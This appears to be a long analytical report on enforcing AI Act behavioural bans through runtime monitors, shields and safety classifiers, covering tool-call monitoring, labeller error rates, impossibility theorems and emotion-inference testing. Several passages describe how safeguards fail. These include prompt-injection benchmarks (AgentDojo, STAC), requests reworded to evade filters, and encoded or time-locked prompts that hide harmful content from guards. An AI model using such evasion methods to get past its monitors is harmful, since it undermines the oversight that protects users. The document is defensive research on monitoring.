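In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write each rule as a contract that pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee by the agent. For example, the assumption might be that a company's policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee might be that the agent pays refunds only within the authorised limit. Their system, ContrAgent, compiles each contract into a small automaton, similar to the three-state monitor for the sponsorship rule. It blocks a call only when a violation has become permanent, so the agent can keep working while it is still able to fulfil its duties.

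This division could be useful for behavioural bans because it resembles the one between deployer and provider. The assumption could be that the employer has declared its account type correctly, and the guarantee could be that the assistant returns no emotion label to a workplace account. If a manager received an emotion label, the record would help to determine whether the assumption or the guarantee had failed. The automaton can't detect a false declaration by itself, so someone would still have to check it against the facts.

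*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) predicts violations from an agent's past behaviour. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard describes each moment with a few predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen", and counts how often recorded runs moved from one combination to another. For instance, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off went on to turn it on in 31 of 184 cases, which gives a probability of about 17%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the chance that the rest of the run stays safe, and it intervenes if that chance is too low.

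With household agents, prompting the model again when ProbGuard warned of a violation reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents completed 80% as many tasks as before. Halting the agents instead, under the strictest setting, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but they completed fewer tasks than with prompting. In driving simulations, ProbGuard gave warnings up to about 16 seconds before a violation, without false alarms.

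A probabilistic shield calculates the risk if the agent acts as safely as possible from now on, while ProbGuard calculates the risk if the agent keeps behaving as it did in the recorded runs. A provider that replaces the language model behind the agent should therefore collect new runs. TRAC avoids this problem by sampling the next three steps from the agent itself, but it doesn't predict as far ahead.

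### How far ahead each system looks

The analytics service example shows how these systems differ. Suppose the only rule is that no emotion score may enter a staff record, and the assistant is about to start the service.

| System | What it checks before a call | Would it block the start? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, Progent | Whether a rule forbids this call | No |
| VIGIL | Whether this call, together with earlier ones, breaks a rule | No |
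| Agent-C, ContrAgent | Whether any compliant continuation remains | No, because the service might never write a score |
| MENTOR and other game-based shields | Whether the agent can still comply whatever the environment does | Yes, if the model includes the automatic write |
| ProbGuard | How likely a violation is, based on past runs | Yes, if scores often followed in those runs |

All five systems marked "No" would block the start if someone added a rule against it, so a provider that knows about the automatic write may not need a game. The difference also disappears when every event in a rule is one of the agent's own calls, because the agent can choose a compliant continuation if one exists, and nothing else can interfere. For rules such as "confirm the customer's identity before opening an order", Agent-C's check is as good as a game. Games are worth the extra work when other programs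 react to what the agent does, especially if there are too many combinations for an engineer to list.

### A test on recorded attacks

Developers usually test these systems on tasks they choose themselves. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) instead ran MonPoly, a standard monitor that long predates language-model agents, on records other researchers had already published. They wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one type of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or controlling devices.

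The first set of records came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which emails or web pages contain instructions meant to mislead an agent. In the GPT-4o runs, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). The second set, STAC, contains 483 attacks made up of calls that each look harmless. The rules flagged 347 of these attacks (71.8%). STAC has no harmless runs from which to calculate a false-alarm rate.

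If one run in a hundred were a successful attack and the AgentDojo rates held, only about one alert in 42 would be genuine. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules could help select runs for human review but are not accurate enough to block actions automatically.

The main problem was that the records lacked the events that the rules refer to. None of the AgentDojo runs contained an approval, and only 6 of the 483 STAC attacks did, so "no deletion without approval" amounted to "no deletion" in almost every case. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where moving money is part of the job, the rules flagged 79% of harmless runs. The logic wasn't the cause, since two other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged exactly as many STAC attacks as MonPoly.

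AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals because the user sends only one message per run and has no chance to approve anything. τ-bench has longer conversations, and in 52.5% of its runs the user gave permission before the agent changed any data. None of the three attack benchmarks in the study recorded real times or the state of the system before and after each call. Without real times, nobody can use these records to test a rule such as "export data only within 24 hours of consent".

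Better rules were possible where the records contained more detail. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule on moving money with one that flags a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the customer's earlier account data. Detection in the banking tasks fell from 79% to 70%, but the false-alarm rate fell from 44% to 24%. They also developed a stricter version that accepts a payee as known only if the name came from a lookup the agent itself had made. On these records, the stricter version did not reduce detection or increase false alarms.

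The study covers detection only. Nobody reran the agents with a shield in place, so it doesn't show how they would have reacted to a block. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and at that call in another 18%, so a block could have come in time in those cases.

The most practical result for providers is a list of twelve fields they should record for every event, including the time, the person or program acting, the recipient, the source of the data, the identity of any approval, and the state before and after. Recording them takes little extra work because the software that runs an agent has all of this information when it makes a call. A provider that wants to show an auditor that its shield works will need most of these fields.

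### Tool calls and speech

The third benchmark in the offline study, R-Judge, contains 571 records, and in most of the unsafe ones the harm lies in what the agent wrote, such as false information, dangerous advice or private details. The five rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones, so they barely distinguished the two groups. Anand and colleagues state the same limit for MENTOR, which checks an agent's tool calls but can't ensure that what the agent says is correct.

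A provider can block exactly the tool calls that a rule forbids, because software defines those calls. There is a finite list of tools, each call has named fields, and a call has no effect until the software runs it. The block is reliable if every call passes through the shield, the fields contain the facts the rule refers to, and the model covers the events the tool triggers. These conditions are demanding, but engineers can check each one.

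Parts of several behavioural bans meet these conditions:

| Part of a ban | Where it happens | What a provider can block |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an emotion analysis for a workplace account | Tool call | Every such call, if the account type is correct |
| Writing an emotion score into a staff record | Tool call | Every write to that field |
| Adding a person's face to a recognition database | Tool call | Every addition without a recorded legal basis |
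| Telling a manager that an employee sounded angry | Speech | Messages that a labeller recognises |
| Pressing a customer to buy something | Speech | Messages that a labeller recognises |

Some tool calls also contain speech. A staff record may have a "notes" field, which can hold a sentence about an employee's mood just as a chat can. A provider can reduce the problem by replacing free text with a fixed list of permitted entries. If a field must remain free text, the shield needs a labeller for it, and the shield's guarantee is only as reliable as the labels.

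Software can hold back a message just as it can hold back a tool call, but choosing which messages to hold back requires judging what they mean, and some of those judgements will be wrong. The resulting filter may still be well worth having.

Looking ahead is even harder in speech, because the environment is a person. A strict shield has to guard against every reaction its model includes. A person might respond to almost any message with a harmful decision, so if the model included all these reactions, the shield would block nearly every message. A probabilistic shield would need to estimate how likely a particular customer is to make a harmful decision after each possible reply, and effects on a person are the hardest kind of predicate to determine.

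Manipulation sometimes ends in a tool call, such as a purchase or a transfer of savings. A provider can require the customer's confirmation before the call, and a shield can enforce that requirement without exception. This protects customers from purchases they never agreed to, but a customer the assistant has successfully manipulated will confirm the purchase.

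## How well can software judge meaning, and what are the limits?

A speech filter can be no more accurate than the labeller it relies on. In 2025 and 2026, researchers compared many labellers with human reviewers. The best labellers are good enough to select cases for review, but when violations are rare, they raise too many false alarms to enforce a ban alone. Theorists have also proved that no filter can enforce certain rules perfectly, although these proofs matter less for real systems than they first appear to.

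### Classifiers and policy-reading models

Trained safety classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, learn from examples that people have labelled as safe or unsafe, usually under a fixed list of categories like violence and self-harm. Adding a category generally means collecting new examples and retraining the classifier.

Policy-reading models take a written rule and a case and return a verdict, so a company can change the rule by editing the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, as does the model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), which can write out its reasoning before the verdict. Such reasoning can help a reviewer, but OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the model's reasoning may contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy it received.

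OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for nuanced subjects, especially if a developer has too few examples to train a classifier and can accept slower answers. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate. Few providers will have that many recorded violations of the bans in Article 5, so most will probably have to start with a model that applies a written policy.

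### Accuracy on test sets

In one of its internal tests, OpenAI gave the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. The model was correct in 46.3% of cases, slightly more than the much larger GPT-5 (43.2%). This scoring is strict, because a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right in only 47% of cases. On two public test sets, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%.

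Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on real posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers judged each of 4,000 posts under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. The models then received the same rules, about 3,000 words in all. These are the results for the best model, Gemini 3.5:

| Posts | Share that broke the rules | Violations the model caught | Alarms that were right |
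|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2.7% | 67% | 55% |
| Unflagged, but similar to posts Bluesky had flagged | 34.6% | 87% | 80% |
| Flagged by Bluesky | 83.7% | 97% | 88% |

Testing a model on already-flagged posts greatly overstates how well it would work in ordinary use. The random sample contained only about 27 violations, so its figures are rough, but they imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. Bluesky's own moderation system raised no false alarms on that sample but caught only 12% of the violations.

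Models that received only short definitions of each category flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. A provider that gives its labeller a one-line ban should therefore expect many avoidable false alarms.

### New policies, languages and long conversations

Classifiers trained on one set of rules adapt poorly to others. On the random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard had an F1 score of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in its instructions. The general-purpose model Meta developed it from scored 0.44. With its own categories, Llama Guard also flagged 15% of posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and government bodies, though the human reviewers considered none of these posts violations.

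The problem is worse for agents, because the same action can be allowed in one company and forbidden in another. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 1,000 agent records, each paired with its own list of rules. Half the records broke at least one rule. Two versions of Qwen3Guard, a classifier with fixed categories, caught only 26% and 27% of the violations. On a second test set, DynaBench, they caught about 2%.

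Feng and colleagues trained a model partly on pairs of cases in which the agent did the same thing under different rules. It judged 89% of their test cases correctly but only 72% of those in DynaBench. A provider with its own rules should probably expect accuracy closer to 72%. Other attempts to train models to adapt to different rules have had similar problems. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding written policies to the training data raised a model's score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test with similar policies but barely helped on two others. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), image classifiers trained under a policy at one extreme of a five-level scale lost much of their accuracy under policies at the other extreme.

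Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, took rules from 17 laws, draft laws and guidelines on AI and wrote test cases in the original languages, covering 13 language settings. This is closer to the task of enforcing Article 5 than moderating social media is. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each case:

| Cases | Violations caught | False-alarm rate |
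|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 94% | 27% |
| Requests in professional or bureaucratic language | 72% | Under 1% |
| Borderline answers from an AI system | 44% | Under 1% |

Of ten other existing models that did not receive the rules, seven caught 5% or fewer of the forbidden borderline answers. Even the larger of the two models the researchers trained for this benchmark caught only 49%. Real cases may be harder, because Zhao and colleagues kept only benchmark cases on which at least four of five language models agreed about the label.

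An average over 13 language settings can also hide large differences. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on general knowledge questions in 14 languages, and the larger version scored 85% in Spanish but 60% in Yoruba. That test didn't involve classifying content, but a model that understands Yoruba less well than Spanish will probably also judge Yoruba messages less accurately.

Long conversations cause a different kind of failure. In *LongGuard* (2026), researchers hid unsafe content in harmless text of increasing length. As the text grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the share of unsafe content that the models caught fell from 76% to 25%. When the unsafe content recurred throughout the longer text, the models still caught about two-thirds of it. The main problem was therefore that harmless text diluted the unsafe part. False alarms increased only slightly, so a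 provider that tracked only complaints about wrongful blocks might never notice the drop in detection.

Checking a few messages at a time reduces the dilution, but errors accumulate over the turns, and the labeller can miss a violation that is visible only in the whole conversation. Alamdari and colleagues found that language models lose accuracy when the relevant events are far apart, so giving the labeller the whole conversation at once doesn't fully solve that problem.

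### How far humans agree

All these error rates treat human or model labels as the right answer, but human reviewers often disagree with one another. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when violations are rare. Two reviewers who each labelled a random 3% of posts as violations would agree on 94% of posts, but their κ would be about zero, where 1 means perfect agreement.

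On some tasks, a language model agrees with humans about as well as they agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a model judged whether an AI system's response broke a particular rule. The model agreed with the human reviewers in 86.7% of comparisons (κ = 0.71), and the humans agreed with each other in 88.9% (κ = 0.76). Agreement was lower in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which required a finer distinction about what happened to a claim after a user disputed it. There, κ was 0.52 between model and human and 0.54 between two humans. Not every model judge does this well relative to the difficulty of its task. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), an automated judge and a human rater gave the same label to only 72 of 105 responses. Because there was only one human rater, it is unclear how much of the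 disagreement came from the judge's errors.

Matching human agreement is less impressive when humans agree poorly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to mental health questions, using shared instructions. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and values below 0.40 are generally considered unacceptable. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most damage.

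Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists' ratings differed because of their priorities, not carelessness. One gave priority to immediate safety, another to keeping the person engaged, and the third to cultural context, and their ratings differed consistently in line with these views. An average of such ratings may not represent anyone's considered judgement. Three people are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would rate the responses, but their differences show that training and written instructions don't guarantee agreement.

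Good overall agreement can also depend on easy cases. The two reviewers of the Bluesky posts had a κ of 0.81. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two reviewers to judge only posts on which two models disagreed, and say which model had decided better, κ was 0.27. Many disputes about a ban will be over hard cases like these.

An error rate is therefore unclear until someone specifies whose verdicts count as correct. If two reviewers disagree on 11% of cases, "the labeller is wrong in 1% of cases" could refer to either reviewer's verdicts. The provider also has to specify which model it uses as the labeller, because switching to a newer one could change many verdicts even if the rule stays the same. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), any two language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the samples.

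### One violation in 10,000

As with the voice assistant, when violations are rare, most of even a good labeller's alarms are false. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 violates a rule, and a labeller catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, which is better than most of the results above. In a million conversations, it would raise 10,098 alarms, of which only 99, or about one in a hundred, would be correct.

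In general, if p is the share of conversations that violate the rule, c the share of violations caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Catching more violations barely helps. Even if the labeller caught every violation, about 99% of its alarms would still be false. What matters is the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Alarms that are right |
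|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

With the accuracy that Gemini 3.5 achieved on random Bluesky posts, only about one alarm in 225 would be right.

A provider may get fewer false alarms if most of its traffic looks nothing like a violation. Gemini 3.5 flagged none of the 1,000 posts from verified organisations, and a manipulation labeller is unlikely to flag many conversations about spreadsheet formulas. But a test on 1,000 cases is too small to establish a false-alarm rate anywhere near 0.01%, and conversations that resemble violations will still produce false alarms.

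Whether a provider should block on such alarms depends on how much harm a mistaken block does. If the filter only makes the model rewrite a reply, stopping 99 violations may justify 9,999 unnecessary rewrites in a million conversations, but it would not justify suspending 9,999 innocent customers.

Human review helps, but it is labour-intensive and imperfect. At two minutes per alarm, 10,098 alarms take about 337 hours, or a full working day for 42 people. After hours of reading conversations that software has marked as suspicious, reviewers can easily mistake an innocent one for a violation. If they confirm all 99 real violations but also 5% of the false alarms, they will confirm about 500 innocent conversations, and only about one in six confirmed cases will be right.

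Screening in two stages takes less computing power. A small, fast classifier checks everything, and a slower, more accurate model judges only what the classifier flags. OpenAI uses its internal policy-reading model for the second stage. In some cases it also runs the model in the background while the conversation continues. This avoids delays, but the user may see a message before the model has judged it.

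If the second model catches 95% of the violations it receives, has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and makes errors unrelated to the classifier's, it confirms 94 real violations and 100 false alarms. Almost half of the final alarms are right, compared with one in a hundred before. But every innocent conversation the second model sees has already misled the classifier, so it will probably make more errors than it would on ordinary traffic. If it wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms, about 2,000 would remain, and fewer than one final alarm in twenty would be right. A provider should therefore test the second stage on real alarms from the first rather than on a random sample. The second stage also can't catch violations that the classifier missed.

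### When an exact filter exists

Better models will reduce these error rates. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) determine mathematically whether the rates could ever reach zero for a simplified model of a filter.

A policy, in the formal sense used here, is a set of forbidden strings, where a string is any finite sequence of characters. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks or passes the output. The guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some program, given any string, always finishes and correctly determines whether the policy forbids it.

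The paper's central theorem is that if a language model can produce every string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

If a program decides the policy, it can serve as the exact guard. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists. By definition, it only has to be right about outputs that the model can produce in response to the given prompt. To classify a string w, a program must therefore first find a prompt that can produce w. It tries every combination of a prompt and the model's random choices, in a fixed order, until the model produces w. This search always ends because the model can produce every string. The program then returns the guard's verdict on that prompt and w. Since the guard is exact, this program decides the policy.

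If the policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many strings. If a guard misclassified only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and the corrected program would decide the policy. For the same reason, any guard that blocks every forbidden string must also block infinitely many permitted strings.

A ban on listed phrases is decidable because a program can search for them, but the rule "never output a program that deletes files" is undecidable. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Given any program, we can write a second one that runs the first in a simulation that can't touch any files, then deletes the files if the simulation stops. The second program deletes files exactly if the first one stops, so an exact guard for this rule would solve Turing's problem.

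Amer and colleagues prove a matching theorem for monitors that watch a running program and can stop each action. An exact monitor exists if and only if a program can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden. The proof is similar. The sequences that a monitor allows form a decidable set, and an exact monitor allows all permitted sequences and no others.

Blocking a forbidden action when a program attempts it is often much easier than predicting it from the program's code. No software can always tell from the code whether a program will ever delete a file, but a monitor can wait until the program tries to and then stop it. Waiting doesn't help if the forbidden action is delivering a message with a certain meaning, because the monitor must still judge what each message means before deciding whether to block it.

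### Hidden content and limited computing time

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) reach a stronger conclusion about filters that judge meaning, and it holds even when output length is limited. They assume that a model can transform its output in any way a user requests, that the user may know how to reverse the transformation, and that the filter doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse. A disguised version of a forbidden text should then count as forbidden too, since the user can recover the content.

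Suppose the filter permits some strings and forbids others. For any permitted string, some reversible transformation produces it from a forbidden one. The user might know how to reverse that transformation, so the filter must forbid the permitted string too. A consistent filter must therefore permit everything or nothing.

The argument is valid, but it implies that even an ordinary cake recipe is suspect, because somebody might be able to decode it into something else. A real filter can check the request as well as the output, and an unusual request to disguise an answer is a warning sign. Glukhov and colleagues draw the more modest practical conclusion that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, using access controls and user monitoring as well as filters.

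Amer and colleagues note that this result doesn't contradict theirs. They treat a policy as a fixed set of strings, whereas Glukhov and colleagues let it depend on what the recipient can decode.

Even if an exact filter exists, it may take too long to run. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that some language models have no good prompt filter that runs much faster than the model itself. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to write but take a set amount of computing time to read. The model has enough time to read a harmful request inside such a puzzle, but the faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The proof relies on the standard but unproven assumption that secure time-lock puzzles exist.

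This is a concern for two-stage checks, in which the first filter must use much less compute than the model. Ball and colleagues also prove that for some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can separate harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if the filter has more time than the model. They concede that the models in their proofs are contrived, and that filtering outputs is easy whenever harm is easy to recognise. The results rule out a method that works for every possible model, but they don't show that any current model is impossible to filter.

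### What the theorems leave open

Every model in use has a maximum output length, so Amer and colleagues' theorem on guards does not strictly apply to any of them. A maximum length allows only finitely many outputs, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would make an exact guard. Such a list is useless in practice because a model with 100,000 possible tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs. If the policy is undecidable, no single method can produce the right list for every length limit, but a particular system may still have a practical guard.

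The theorem also places no lower limit on the average error. A guard could be wrong about infinitely many strings that no model will produce in the next thousand years. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks a permitted one less than, say, once in a million times. It allows only the permitted outputs on a finite list of likely ones, and someone would still have to compile that list correctly.

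A filter with a low average error rate can still fail often when people try to evade it. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 comes from someone trying to get around the filter, and half of these attempts succeed. A million conversations then contain 50 violations, even if the filter never fails in ordinary use. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard recognised 72% of forbidden requests in professional language, but only 43% after they altered the requests to evade detection. The error rate on ordinary traffic should therefore be reported alongside the rate from tests that deliberately try to evade the filter.

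It is also unclear whether the theorems cover the bans in Article 5. The theorems apply to a policy that classifies every string as "forbidden" or "permitted", and a ban that depends on "significant harm" can't do that until someone defines the term. Amer and colleagues prove that no exact guard exists for messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but their proof assumes an idealised recipient who carries out every instruction perfectly and has unlimited time and memory. They state that this is not a theorem about persuasion. The errors in the experiments above have more ordinary causes, such as vague rules, unfamiliar policies and diluted evidence, and providers can reduce several of these.

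### Bans written as tolerated error rates

Amer and colleagues recommend that policymakers stop writing "the system must never output X" if X depends on meaning or effect. They would instead state a tolerated error rate, the pattern of use to which it applies, the kind of attacker the system has to withstand, and who reviews the mistakes. For the shopping assistant, "never recommend a sponsored product before disclosing the sponsorship" might become:

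- In a random sample of last month's conversations, at most 1 in 10,000 contains an undisclosed recommendation, according to a majority of three reviewers.
- Testers who try to provoke such a recommendation succeed in at most 2% of attempts.
- The filter wrongly blocks at most 1 in 1,000 compliant messages.
- A named employee reviews disputed cases and can change the filter.

The numbers are invented, and it would take a large sample to show that a system meets them. But this version can be checked, and the third condition stops a provider from passing by blocking every recommendation.

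One objection is that a ban that tolerates violations is no longer a ban. If a chatbot cheats someone out of their savings, the harm to them is the same even if the company stayed within its quota of violations. The objection is especially strong for child sexual abuse material, where any published quota would be indefensible.

Amer and colleagues discuss the related view that when the stakes are high enough, any possibility of an unsafe output is intolerable. They reply that blocking can be dangerous too, because a filter may withhold a warning or remedy that someone needs. This is a good reply for medical or security advice but a much weaker one for sexual images, since wrongly refusing to generate one seldom endangers anybody. For such images, a provider can accept a very high false-alarm rate or leave out the function altogether.

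A better reply is to keep the ban absolute and use the error rate only to judge whether the provider's precautions were good enough. Each violation would remain unlawful, just as all theft is illegal even though a shop's alarm isn't expected to catch every thief. This fits the Commission's guidelines, under which providers should take effective measures that are feasible and proportionate.

The separation works best when a customer breaks the ban and the provider only failed to prevent it. When a chatbot manipulates its users, the provider's own system breaks the ban, and a provider that has met its target will want regulators to treat that as full compliance. If they agreed, a provider with a billion conversations a month and a tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000 could let its chatbot manipulate users in 100,000 of those conversations without breaking the law.

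## Can a ban on inferring emotions at work be checked?

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act forbids using AI to infer a person's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A breach requires neither harm nor a change in anyone's behaviour, so this looks like one of the easier bans to check. Programs can check several parts of it if someone records the right facts. The hardest part to check is whether a system "infers" emotions, because it can react to an employee's tone of voice without naming an emotion, and no record of a single run would show that reaction.

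### The elements of the ban

The European Commission lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply: someone supplies or uses an AI system, the system infers emotions, it does so at work or in education, and no medical or safety reason applies.

Article 3(39) adds a further condition by defining an emotion recognition system as one that serves to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data that technical processing derives from someone's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, gait or typing rhythm. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission reads it in line with the definition, so software that infers emotions from the content of written text falls outside the ban. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page guide from Denmark's agency for digital government, limits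 the ban in the same way.

| Element | Where the Commission draws the line | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric data | Voice and typing rhythm count; the content of a text doesn't | Form of the data |
| A natural person | One employee's mood counts; the general mood of a crowd doesn't | A recorded field, if the system stores results by person |
| Workplace or education | Job applicants, volunteers and online classes count; a language app that someone uses privately doesn't | Context of use |
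| Emotion | Anger and boredom count; pain and fatigue don't | Meaning of the output |
| Inference | "She is happy" counts; "she is smiling" doesn't | Meaning of the output, or what happens inside the system |
| Medical or safety reason | Certified medical devices count; burnout screening and theft prevention don't | Context of use, and a judgement about necessity |

Some of these distinctions are narrow. For example, the ban doesn't cover a camera that warns a lorry driver about drowsiness, because fatigue is a physical state. It does cover a camera that measures an office worker's boredom, though both may rely on drooping eyelids. A provider could rename its boredom score "fatigue" and pass a check on field names. The Commission foresaw a similar trick and said a company can't escape the ban by reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger.

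A call centre may use voice analysis to detect anger in a caller, but not in the employee who answers. The model, the call and the output can be the same in both cases, with only the speaker differing. If the telephone system records the two speakers on separate channels, the channel identifies the speaker, and the provider can accept only the customer's channel. If both are recorded on a single channel, software has to separate the voices first, and some of the employee's speech will probably get through.

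The Commission allows some systems to pick up employees' emotions incidentally. A system that screens a football crowd for aggression will also screen the stewards, but it falls outside the ban because employees' emotions are not its main target. Deployers must still use safeguards and make sure the employees suffer no disadvantage.

The exceptions for therapeutic use and safety are both narrow. Therapeutic use means a medical device with a CE mark, the label for products that meet EU requirements. A program can look up whether a device has one. Safety covers life and health but not property. For example, an employer may measure stress in someone who operates dangerous machinery, but may not reuse the data to judge that person's performance. The employer must also consider whether a less intrusive method would do, and the Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion first. A program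 can confirm that the opinion exists but can't judge whether it is correct.

In one of the Commission's examples, a call centre may use emotion recognition to train its staff if the human resources department never sees the results and the tool has no impact on the employment relationship. Access permissions can show whether the first condition is met. The second depends on the tool's effects, and checking it requires knowing whether an employee would have been promoted without the tool, which no log records.

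### Why "do not infer" is harder than "do not report"

A rule against reporting an employee's emotion applies to outputs, so a monitor can check the output fields and a labeller can check the text with some error rate. A rule against inferring an employee's emotion also applies to what happens between the input and the output.

Suppose the voice assistant takes in audio directly, summarises staff calls and ranks them by how urgently a manager should follow up. The audio carries tone as well as words, and the model may have learned in training that angry voices go with urgent problems. If it has, calls from angry employees will tend to rank near the top, and the manager will receive something close to a list of who is angry, even though the system never outputs an emotion label.

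It is unclear whether a call ranking that closely follows anger counts as inferring emotions under the Act. The Commission describes inference broadly, as a system deducing information through its own analytical processes, including machine learning. A footnote to the guidelines suggests that the capability to infer emotions may be enough when a company puts a system on the market. But the definition in Article 3(39) depends on purpose, and the purpose of this feature is to rank calls. The example of the football stewards also favours the provider. I think a provider could at first defend the link with anger as accidental, but not after a test had shown the provider how close it was.

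Examining a model's internal activity only partly helps to show whether it infers emotions. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the speaker's emotion from that activity. If the probe succeeds, the model contains information about the emotion. The audio file contains that information too, so its presence doesn't prove inference. A probe alone doesn't show that the model uses the information, so a tester also needs to check whether the speaker's tone changes what the system does.

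### Non-interference

One requirement that Schneider's halting monitors can't enforce is that secret data must not influence what an outsider can observe. Computer security researchers call this non-interference. Here the "secret" is the emotional tone of the voice, and the strong reading of "do not infer" is that outputs must not depend on tone when all else is equal. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the requirement has to be about probabilities:

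P(output | words, tone₁) = P(output | words, tone₂)

This must hold for every output, every sequence of words and every pair of tones, with the speaker, the account settings and everything else held constant.

Non-interference is a hyperproperty, which Clarkson and Schneider (2010) define in *Hyperproperties* as a set of sets of traces. Whether a system satisfies it therefore depends on all the system's possible traces taken together.

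A small example shows why non-interference can't be an ordinary property. Take three systems that hear the same words in a calm or an angry voice and either recommend a follow-up or don't:

| System | Output for the calm voice | Output for the angry voice | Does tone make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follow-up | Follow-up | No |
| B | No follow-up | No follow-up | No |
| C | No follow-up | Follow-up | Yes |

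A monitor that reads one run at a time can't check non-interference, even with perfect labels. It would need a set of permitted traces such that a system satisfies non-interference exactly when all its traces are in the set. No such set can exist. Systems A and B satisfy non-interference, so the set would have to contain all four of their traces. Both of C's traces are among those four, so C would pass too, although its output depends on tone.

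If a system always gives the same output for the same input, two traces are enough to prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this kind 2-safety. If outputs are random, one pair is not enough, because the same recording might produce different answers on two attempts. The tester then needs to compare many pairs statistically.

Non-interference also doesn't match the ban exactly. It is too strict because an assistant that ignored tone completely would misinterpret remarks such as "you sent it", which can be a statement or a question, and "great, another meeting", which is usually a complaint. It is too lenient as well, because a system could calculate an anger score, immediately delete it and still satisfy non-interference, despite having inferred an emotion. A sensible compromise is to apply the requirement only to outputs that could affect the employee, such as ratings,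 rankings and messages to managers, and to check separately that the system contains no component that calculates emotion scores.

### Testing with paired recordings

A tester can check the narrower requirement with pairs of recordings that have the same words but a different tone:

1. Write scripts that resemble real calls, and have many speakers record each one in a calm voice and in an angry voice.
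2. Match the recordings for volume and length as far as possible, and have listeners confirm that they can hear the difference in emotion.
3. Run both recordings through the system under identical settings, several times each.
4. Compare the outputs on a measure chosen in advance, such as whether the system recommends a follow-up.

The repeated runs show how much the output varies by chance. Tone affects the output only if outputs differ more between the two recordings than between repeated runs of the same one.

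Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs once each. In 910 pairs, both recordings get the same recommendation. In 60 pairs only the angry version leads to a follow-up, and in 30 only the calm version does. If tone made no difference, each of those 90 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would then occur about twice in 1,000 such tests, so the tester has good evidence that tone affects the ranking. (The numbers are invented. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they won't be if two actors recorded all of them.)

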